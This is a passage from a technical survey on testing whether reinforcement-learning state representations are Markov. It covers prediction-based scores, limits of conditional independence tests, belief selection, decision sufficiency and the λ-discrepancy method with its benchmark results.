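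Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the partial correlations with two stages of prediction. A random forest first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Two linear regressions then predict the forest's errors, one from the current step alone and one that also uses the two steps before it. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are their mean squared errors on later data, the score is

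$$\frac{M_1 - M_2}{M_1},$$

with negative values set to zero.

The evaluation paired six control tasks with three learning algorithms. This gave 16 pairs rather than 18 because one algorithm can't handle discrete actions. Mysore added noise to recordings of trained agents. Each noise value was $\alpha$ times the previous one plus fresh noise with variance 1. Testing each pair with six values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.9 and ten seeds gave 960 runs.

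The score rose with $\alpha$ in 7 of the 16 pairs, most clearly in the running task HalfCheetah, where the rank correlation reached 0.78. It fell in 8 pairs and showed no clear trend in one. In a second experiment, Mysore trained new agents under the noise. The strongest noise significantly reduced the reward in 13 of the 16 pairs. In the worst case, an agent's reward on HalfCheetah fell from 8,920 to -42.

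Mysore attributes the 8 reversals to the random forest. In tasks with few observation dimensions and regular motion, the forest can fit the noise pattern in the first stage and leave nothing for the second. The score uses predictions for each step only from trees that did not train on that step, but this precaution is weak because those trees did train on neighboring steps of the same run.

There is also a simpler explanation, which is not in the paper. More strongly correlated noise can make the past less useful. Suppose a sensor measures a quantity that stays fixed during a run and has variance 1 across runs. The best prediction of the next reading has a mean squared error of

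$$1 + (1-\alpha)^2 v,$$

where $v$ is the remaining uncertainty about the quantity. At $\alpha = 0.1$, using three readings instead of one lowers $v$ from 0.50 to 0.28, which reduces the error by 13%. At $\alpha = 0.9$, it lowers $v$ from 0.84 to 0.83, and the error falls by about 0.01%. Even a perfect version of the score would therefore fall as $\alpha$ rises. The noise is itself a Markov process, and at high $\alpha$ the latest reading already predicts most of the next one.

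Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.9 increases the noise variance about fivefold, as Mysore acknowledges, so the agents may have lost reward because of the amount of noise rather than its correlation. Some of the lost information may also be missing from the history, in which case no encoder could recover it.

A smaller experiment on CartPole avoids this difficulty by hiding the two velocities. The score rose from 0 to 0.42, and an ordinary agent's reward fell from 500 to 43. An agent that also saw the two previous observations earned the full 500, so in this case the history contained the missing information.

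The score depended heavily on the policy used to gather the data. With the same velocities hidden, it was 0.002 under a random policy. Scores were also near zero for random policies in the noise experiment. These low scores are better counted as misses, because hidden velocities and correlated noise make the observations non-Markov under a random policy too. Mysore instead reads them as a sign that the score doesn't raise false alarms. The score has no guaranteed limit on either misses or false alarms.

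### Why no test works everywhere

Some errors are unavoidable if the latent state is continuous. Suppose the encoder in the hidden-coin example outputs $z + 10^{-12}w$ instead of $z$. The latent state now determines the discarded coin $w$, so ZP holds exactly. But a neural network that receives this number will not distinguish the two values of $w$, so the test will report a gap of 0.693 nats, which is strictly speaking a false alarm.

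There are only four distinct numbers here, so treating each as its own category would reveal the coin. A continuous latent state almost never takes the same value twice, so one can't check whether its last digits contain the missing information. A test that avoided false alarms whenever they do would also miss genuine violations that look the same.

Shah and Peters proved a limit on conditional independence tests in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018). If a test has a false alarm rate of at most 5% for all continuous distributions in which two variables are independent given a third, then it has at most a 5% chance of detecting dependence in any continuous distribution where they are dependent given the third, which is no better than rejecting at random.

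Most practical tests guarantee only that, for each fixed distribution, the false alarm rate falls to 5% as the data grow, and the amount of data needed can differ between distributions. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) settled an open question by proving that no such test can detect every dependence. For every such test, there are dependent distributions on which its detection rate stays arbitrarily close to 5%, however much data it receives.

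Useful tests are still possible under the weaker guarantee. Sutherland constructs one whose detection rate, as the data grow, eventually exceeds 5% for every dependent distribution and approaches 100% whenever a measure of dependence exceeds a chosen threshold. At half the threshold, the rate approaches 52.5%. Lowering the threshold as the data grow would eventually detect every dependence, but the test would then no longer control its false alarm rate for some independent distributions.

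An encoder loses no information about a target exactly when the target is independent of the full input given the encoder's output. Sutherland proves that no test can settle in general whether this holds when the encoder keeps some coordinates of a continuous input and drops the rest, as a window of recent observations does with fixed-length histories. The proof doesn't cover every encoder, since an invertible encoder, for example, never loses information.

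There are several ways around the theorem:

- If the latent state takes separate values, such as the states of an automaton, one can test each value on its own. Sutherland proves that such a test can limit false alarms at every sample size and still detect every dependence eventually.
- If one knows the distribution of one of the two variables given the third, one can simulate what independence would look like and compare it with the data.
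- If the distributions change smoothly with the latent state, one can compare histories whose latent states are close together.

*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) develops the last approach and lists other assumptions that serve the same purpose, such as a known parametric model. The guarantees for separate latent states assume independent samples, so the test should use a single step from each episode or a method designed for sequences.

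None of these assumptions helps with histories or actions that the data don't contain, as in Murjani and Patel's example of an agent that only waited.

### Choosing among approximate beliefs

Choosing the best of a few candidate encoders is easier than deciding whether one encoder is exactly right. Jiang studies this selection problem for simulators with hidden states. Given several programs that each take a history and draw a hidden state from an approximate belief, the task is to identify the correct one. The theory assumes that one of them is correct.

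The simulator can produce histories together with their true hidden states. To compare two candidates, one draws many hidden states from each for the same history, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and then applies it to the true hidden state and a fresh draw from each candidate. Over many histories, the better candidate is the one whose draws receive the same average label as the true states. The classifier takes only hidden states as input, so there is no need to design a network that processes histories. The number of histories required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates and doesn't depend on how complicated the histories are.

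One can also compare the next observation that each candidate predicts. This comparison ignores hidden variables that never affect any observation, which is an advantage, but it can select a harmful belief. In the T-maze, suppose a candidate always gives the agent's correct position but samples the goal at random while the agent is in the corridor, then gives the correct goal again at the junction. Every one-step prediction is right, since the corridor looks the same for both goals. But if a planner draws a hidden state in the corridor and simulates the rest of the episode from it, the goal is wrong half the time. For a policy that remembers the color, the estimated value is half the true one.

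Jiang shows that drawing a new hidden state after every simulated step avoids this failure. In the T-maze, the new draw at the junction corrects the goal. But redrawing uses the imperfect belief repeatedly, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose the belief's average error is $\epsilon$ in total variation. The bound on the error in value is $\epsilon V_{\max}$ for a belief selected by hidden states and used once, but with repeated draws it is multiplied by the number of remaining steps. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 20 steps left, the bound rises from 1% to 20% of the largest possible value. The bound for repeated draws also requires the simulated policy to be the one that gathered the data, or at least to visit similar histories.

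### Testing whether merged situations need different decisions

A prediction test can reject an encoder that is good enough for the agent's decisions. For example, the seven-state encoder for the treasure problem does not reduce the optimal agent's reward. But if leads of 3 and 4 are equally common in the data and the agent keeps listening, the gap for their shared latent state is about 0.057 nats.

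In *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, Li and Shen (2026) directly measure how much worse decisions become when the representation omits information. They study a controller that decides whether a language model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. The controller receives only a few features of the model's internal activations, so it must apply the same decision rule to situations with the same features. These features are extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation with a small number of active features.

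One can compare four average losses: the best possible with full information, the best possible with the features, the best within a restricted family of rules, and that of the rule actually trained. The differences between successive losses measure, in order, the effects of missing information, restricting the rules, and imperfect training. In one test with 16 features, the differences were 0.060, 0.047 and 0.022, on a loss scale from 0 to 1. Missing information therefore accounted for less than half of the excess loss, which the trained rule's loss alone would not have shown.

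For the language model SmolLM2, two people rated responses to requests. With two on/off features and the text of the governing policy, the information gap ranged from 0.0345 to 0.1166, depending on the set of requests and the autoencoder. The two highest values, 0.1166 and 0.1082, came from 96 situations in policy areas that Li and Shen had not used to select the features. They resampled whole policy areas to estimate the uncertainty, for the same reason one should resample whole episodes. The lower confidence bounds were above zero, but they don't account for errors in the ratings.

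Testing decisions requires more than comparing pairs. Under RP and ZP, two histories are enough to show that an encoder fails. But suppose three situations share the same features and have these losses:

| | Clarify | Refuse | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Situation 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Situation 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Any two of the three histories have a perfect decision in common, but all three do not. Even a randomized choice has an expected loss of at least 1/3 on at least one of them. Li and Shen prove that with $m$ possible decisions, checking groups of at most $m$ histories is enough to find any conflict. They built a controlled example of a three-way conflict, but the candidate they found in natural language did not replicate when they repeated the test.

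The gap often disappeared when the controller received more features. With enough features, nearly every tested situation can have its own combination, so the best rule can assign each one its own decision. Similarly, an encoder that gives every recorded history its own latent state passes the test, even if it would merge new histories incorrectly.

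## Can value estimates show that a state is not Markov?

The tests so far give the history to a predictor and check whether its predictions improve. Another kind of test estimates the value of each latent state in two ways, one of which relies on the Markov property, and compares the results. It needs neither a history nor a model of observations.

### Two ways to estimate value

Suppose an agent follows a fixed latent policy. It can estimate the value of a latent state by averaging the whole discounted returns that followed its visits there, which is the Monte Carlo method:

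$$V^{\text{MC}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid z_t = z\,].$$

This average makes no assumption about the latent states. One-step TD learning instead takes everything after the first reward from its own estimate for the next latent state:

$$V^{\text{TD}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r_t + \gamma V^{\text{TD}}(z_{t+1}) \mid z_t = z\,].$$

If the next latent state leaves out something that affects later rewards, the estimate leaves it out too. The solution is then the policy's value in the averaged model.

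TD(λ) lies between the two. Let $G^{(n)}$ be the return that uses $n$ real rewards and then the estimated value of the latent state reached. TD(λ) averages over all $n$:

$$V^\lambda(z) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[(1-\lambda)\sum_{n\ge1}\lambda^{n-1}G^{(n)} \;\Big|\; z_t = z\Big].$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is one-step TD, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is Monte Carlo. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

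In the 2024 paper that supplied the T-maze example, Allen and colleagues work out what TD(λ) converges to in a POMDP when the latent state is the latest observation:

$$Q^\lambda = W\,(I - \gamma T K^\lambda)^{-1} R, \qquad K^\lambda = \lambda K^{\text{keep}} + (1-\lambda)K^{\text{redraw}}.$$

Here $T$ and $R$ are the hidden transitions and rewards, and $W$ gives the share of each hidden state among the visits to an observation, with a visit at step $t$ weighted by $\gamma^t$. The formula can be read as the value of an imaginary process. After each step, the process keeps its hidden state with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise redraws it from the hidden states with the same observation, in the proportions $W$. The process never redraws the state under Monte Carlo ($\lambda = 1$) and redraws it after every step under one-step TD ($\lambda = 0$).

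The λ-discrepancy is the weighted distance between two such estimates:

$$\Lambda = \Big(\sum_{z,a} w(z,a)\,\big(Q^{\lambda_1}(z,a) - Q^{\lambda_2}(z,a)\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Every pair of latent state and action that the agent can reach needs a positive weight. If each weight is the pair's frequency under the agent's own policy, the agent can estimate the sum from its experience.

### The value calculation in the T-maze

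Allen and colleagues give a reward of 4 for the correct arm and -0.1 for the wrong one. If the agent walks to the junction and goes up with probability $q$, its average return before discounting is $4.1q - 0.1$ after a blue start and $4 - 4.1q$ after a red start.

One-step TD can't distinguish these cases, because both colors lead to the same corridor observation and so take their value from the same estimate. At the junction, each goal is equally likely, so either turn is worth $(4 - 0.1)/2 = 1.95$ on average. TD passes this value back unchanged to both starting squares.

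| Turn at the junction | Blue, whole returns | Red, whole returns | Either color, one-step TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always up | 4 | -0.1 | 1.95 |
| Up two times in three | 2.63 | 1.27 | 1.95 |
| Up half the time | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

The methods give different value estimates at the start, where the agent sees the color, but the same estimates at the junction, where it needs the color. If the agent turns either way with equal probability, the estimates match everywhere because the color has no effect on the expected return. Comparing them under this policy therefore can't show that the state is not Markov.

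With discounting, the value estimates can differ despite the even turn. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and a corridor of five squares, whole returns give the corridor observation a value of 1.41, while one-step TD gives 1.15. The estimates differ because the five squares look alike but lie at different distances from the reward. This difference would remain even if the agent remembered the color perfectly.

Intermediate values of $\lambda$ weaken the signal. In the imaginary process, the color affects the result only if no swap occurs in the six steps to the junction. Under the policy that always turns up, the undiscounted value of blue is therefore

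$$1.95 + 2.05\,\lambda^6.$$

At $\lambda = 0.95$ this is 3.46, still well above 1.95. In a corridor of 100 squares the exponent would be 101, and the gap between $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0$ would shrink to about 0.01. With whole returns the gap would still be the full 2.05, but the estimate would include the noise of complete episodes.

### Why a small change of policy usually exposes the fault

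The discrepancy is zero for every policy in every MDP. It is also zero in a block process, where each observation identifies its hidden state, so there is no other state to swap to.

For partially observable tasks, Allen and colleagues prove that if at least one policy has a non-zero discrepancy, then almost all policies do. The exceptions have measure zero, so a policy drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being one. The proof uses the formula for $Q^\lambda$, which involves inverting a matrix. Inversion takes only sums, products and quotients, so each estimated value is an analytic function of the action probabilities. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. In the undiscounted T-maze, the gap at the start is $4.1\,|q - \tfrac12|$, which is zero only at $q = \tfrac12$.

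Scott (2022), in *Detecting partial observability in decision processes and improving value with memory*, describes an early example where the hiding policy is harder to guess. The agent passes through a red room, a blue room and a second red room. Going down earns 1 in the first red room, and going up earns 1 in the second. Let $p$ be the probability of going up in a red room, and let $\gamma = 0.5$. For the blue room, the two estimates are

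$$V^{\text{MC}} = 0.5\,p, \qquad V^{\text{TD}} = 0.5\,(1 - 0.75\,p).$$

The two values are equal only at $p = 4/7$. At $p = 0.6$ they are 0.3 and 0.275. Adding one bit of memory that records whether the last room was blue removes the discrepancy for every policy.

A non-zero gap can still be hard to measure. If the T-maze agent turns up 51% of the time, the gap is 0.041, while single returns have a standard deviation of about 2. The gap reaches two standard errors only after around 10,000 episodes of each color. The theorem also guarantees nothing about deterministic policies, because these form a set of measure zero themselves. An agent whose policy has become deterministic should therefore add some random actions before running the test.

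### What the theorem excludes

The theorem's condition, that some policy has a non-zero discrepancy, rules out three kinds of task. In one kind, hidden states share an observation but always occur in the same proportions, whatever came before. Swapping them changes nothing because the state was already a random draw. Allen and colleagues prove that such a POMDP is equivalent to an MDP, so remembering its observations cannot help.

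That reassurance doesn't apply to an encoder that discards part of what the agent sees. The hidden-coin encoder (Example 2 above) halves the reward the agent can get, but its discrepancy is zero. Any encoder that satisfies RP and ZM has zero discrepancy, because its latent MDP gives the correct value for every latent policy.

Rewards can also make the two estimates equal. If all rewards are zero, every value is zero under both methods. The same happens before an agent reaches its first reward.

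The third kind is a task with a special symmetry, such as Parity Check. The agent sees red or blue, then pink or cyan, with all four combinations equally likely. At a white junction, it should turn up if it saw red and pink or blue and cyan, and down otherwise. Neither color alone gives any information about the correct turn, so every observation has an expected return of zero under every policy. An agent that remembers both colors can always turn correctly.

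Adding a little memory can make the two value estimates differ. Suppose the agent stores the first color, always moves up at the turn, and earns 1 for a correct turn and -1 for a wrong one. After red and then pink, averaging whole returns gives a value of 1. One-step TD gives 0, because the next latent state, "white, first color red", follows pink and cyan equally often and so has value 0. Allen and colleagues found that almost any random one-bit memory revealed a discrepancy in Parity Check.

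They call such tasks rare and support this by showing that small changes to Parity Check's starting probabilities or transitions also produce a discrepancy. This shows that the example is fragile, but tasks that people design often have exact symmetries and deterministic transitions, so the rarity of such tasks among random ones is only weak evidence that they are rare in practice.

### Learning what to remember

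A non-zero discrepancy shows that something is missing without identifying it. To find out, Allen and colleagues add a memory whose update rule has adjustable probabilities, and change the rule until the discrepancy falls. For small tasks with known hidden states, they proceed as follows:

1. Draw 100 random policies and keep the one with the largest discrepancy.
2. Combine the task with the memory, so that the agent sees both the observation and the memory state.
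3. Compute the values for $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$ exactly from the formula.
4. Move the memory's update probabilities down the gradient of the discrepancy, and repeat for 20,000 steps.
5. Freeze the memory and train a new policy on observation and memory for 10,000 steps.

The learned memory raised the final policy's return on seven classic small problems, including the T-maze and the tiger problem. On Parity Check, policies without memory did no better than random play, but the method worked once a random memory was added before choosing the policy in step 1.

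In the T-maze, setting the weights $w$ by how often each observation occurs gave less consistent results. The corridor is the most common observation, so the memory is then used mainly to tell corridor squares apart, which does not help the agent choose a turn. Even an agent that remembers the color and plays perfectly gets different value estimates for the corridor, 2.88 from whole returns and 2.36 from one-step TD at $\gamma = 0.9$.

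This contradicts Scott's early hypothesis that a non-zero discrepancy means some memory would improve the return. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) gives a similar example. An agent sees a label on the left or right door, then stands in a dark room that holds either treasure or a tiger. Both labels have the same one-step value, $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$, although only one leads to the treasure. Yet the best policy without memory is as good as any policy that uses the history.

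For larger tasks, Allen and colleagues train a recurrent network with PPO and give it two value networks, which estimate $V^{\lambda_1}$ and $V^{\lambda_2}$ from the same latent state. The value part of the loss is

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V^{\lambda_1}(z) - V^{\lambda_2}(z))^2\big] + (1-\beta)\,(L_1 + L_2),$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the two networks' ordinary training errors. Only the first network guides the policy. The second adds about 12% more parameters and little computing time.

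This version differs from the theory in two ways. The theorems concern values after convergence, while the loss compares estimates that are still changing. Also, the agent in the small problems always keeps its full observation, but here the encoder can lower the discrepancy by discarding information. In the coin-matching game (Example 1 above), a constant latent state gives a value of 5 by both methods, so its discrepancy is zero. The policy loss has to prevent this, since the agent earns more if it looks at the coin.

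### Benchmarks from 2024 and 2025

The 2024 experiments used four tasks. In Battleship, the agent fires at a 10 by 10 grid and learns only whether its last shot hit. In a version of PacMan, it sees 11 bits about its immediate surroundings. In two sizes of RockSample, a rover checks rocks with a sensor that becomes less reliable with distance. It earns a reward of 10 for each good rock it collects and another 10 for leaving.

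Over 30 seeds, the agent with the discrepancy loss learned faster and reached significantly better final performance than both recurrent PPO and PPO without memory on all four tasks. On the larger RockSample, the baselines learned to leave immediately and never improved further. On the small problems, recurrent PPO was already close to optimal and adding the loss made no difference.

The new method had an advantage in tuning, because the search covered 400 combinations of its step size, $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\beta$, against 20 settings for recurrent PPO. But the 400 included agents with two value networks and $\beta = 0$, which switches off the discrepancy loss, and none of these was selected. The selected agents also always had two different values of $\lambda$. Both facts suggest that the loss itself helped.

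The follow-up evidence is weaker. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the 2024 paper, tested the method on 11 tasks alongside recurrent PPO and a transformer with memory. All three did better than agents without memory and worse than agents with more state information. The paper doesn't identify one of the three as best.

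Its settings are another reason for doubt. On 5 of the 11 tasks, the search selected the same value for $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which makes the true discrepancy zero by definition. The loss then only pulls two networks with the same target toward each other. Random choices from the same search would have given equal values on about two tasks. This search didn't include $\beta = 0$, so equal values were the closest option to switching the discrepancy off. On one of the five tasks, the larger RockSample, the 2024 search had chosen 0.1 and 0.5.

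Tao and colleagues also show why higher scores alone don't prove that an agent has recovered hidden information. In several simulated walking tasks with hidden positions or velocities, recurrent agents outperformed memoryless agents that saw the complete state, so the recurrent network must have helped in some way besides supplying missing information. They therefore recommend tasks where more state information clearly improves performance, with other factors roughly equal.

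### When the bias is the main problem

A gap between the two estimates can also mislead the agent while it learns. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) calculates this effect exactly for a small control problem. The agent sees a quantity $v$ and tries to keep it near zero by pushing against it with strength $kv$, while a hidden variable pushes $v$ away. At the best $k$, about 1.65, the control cost is only 10.4% above that of an ideal controller.

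An actor-critic method based on one-step TD doesn't settle at the best $k$. In the long run, the hidden variable restores the motion that the control removes, so large values of $v$ seem to persist. Because the value estimate can depend only on $v$, this apparent persistence makes the estimated cost of large values far too high. At the best $k$, the estimated cost curve is 15 times too steep, with a curvature of 16.7 instead of 1.11. The average update becomes zero only at $k \approx 24.8$, where the cost is 35% above the lowest achievable without memory.

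In simulation, all six runs that started at the best $k$ moved away from it, though they had reached only about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps. The value estimate's features could represent the true average values exactly, so the error came from the one-step targets. In Gözel's deep learning experiments, using more real rewards before relying on the estimate fixed the problem, while adding memory did not. Even in principle, memory could have reduced the cost here by less than a tenth. A large discrepancy can therefore be a reason to raise $\lambda$ as well as to add memory.

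### Comparison with prediction tests

The table shows what each test would report with unlimited data. The prediction test covers both RP and ZP.

| Latent state | Prediction test | λ-discrepancy | Does the best latent policy lose reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze: latest observation, always turn up | violation | non-zero | yes |
| The same, even random turn, no discounting | violation | zero | yes |
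| T-maze: first color and latest observation, $\gamma = 0.9$ | violation | non-zero | no |
| Parity Check: latest observation | violation | zero | yes |
| Hidden coin: the coin discarded | violation | zero | yes |
| Coin matching: constant | violation | zero | yes |
| Robot with a television: position only | none | zero | no |

In these examples, the prediction test detects every violation that the λ-discrepancy detects. This is true in general, because all TD(λ) estimates agree when RP and ZP hold.

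The λ-discrepancy is more practical because it needs only two value functions of the latent state, and many agents already learn one of them. Computing a score such as Mysore's requires predicting the next observation, which is hard for images, and testing ZP requires a predictor that takes long histories as input. If $\lambda_1$ is close enough to 1, the λ-discrepancy can also detect a many-step dependence from a single number, the return.

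However, each measurement applies to only one reward function and one policy. If both arms of the T-maze gave a reward of 4, the color would no longer affect the values and the discrepancy would disappear. Changing the rewards later could bring it back, even if the encoder stayed the same.
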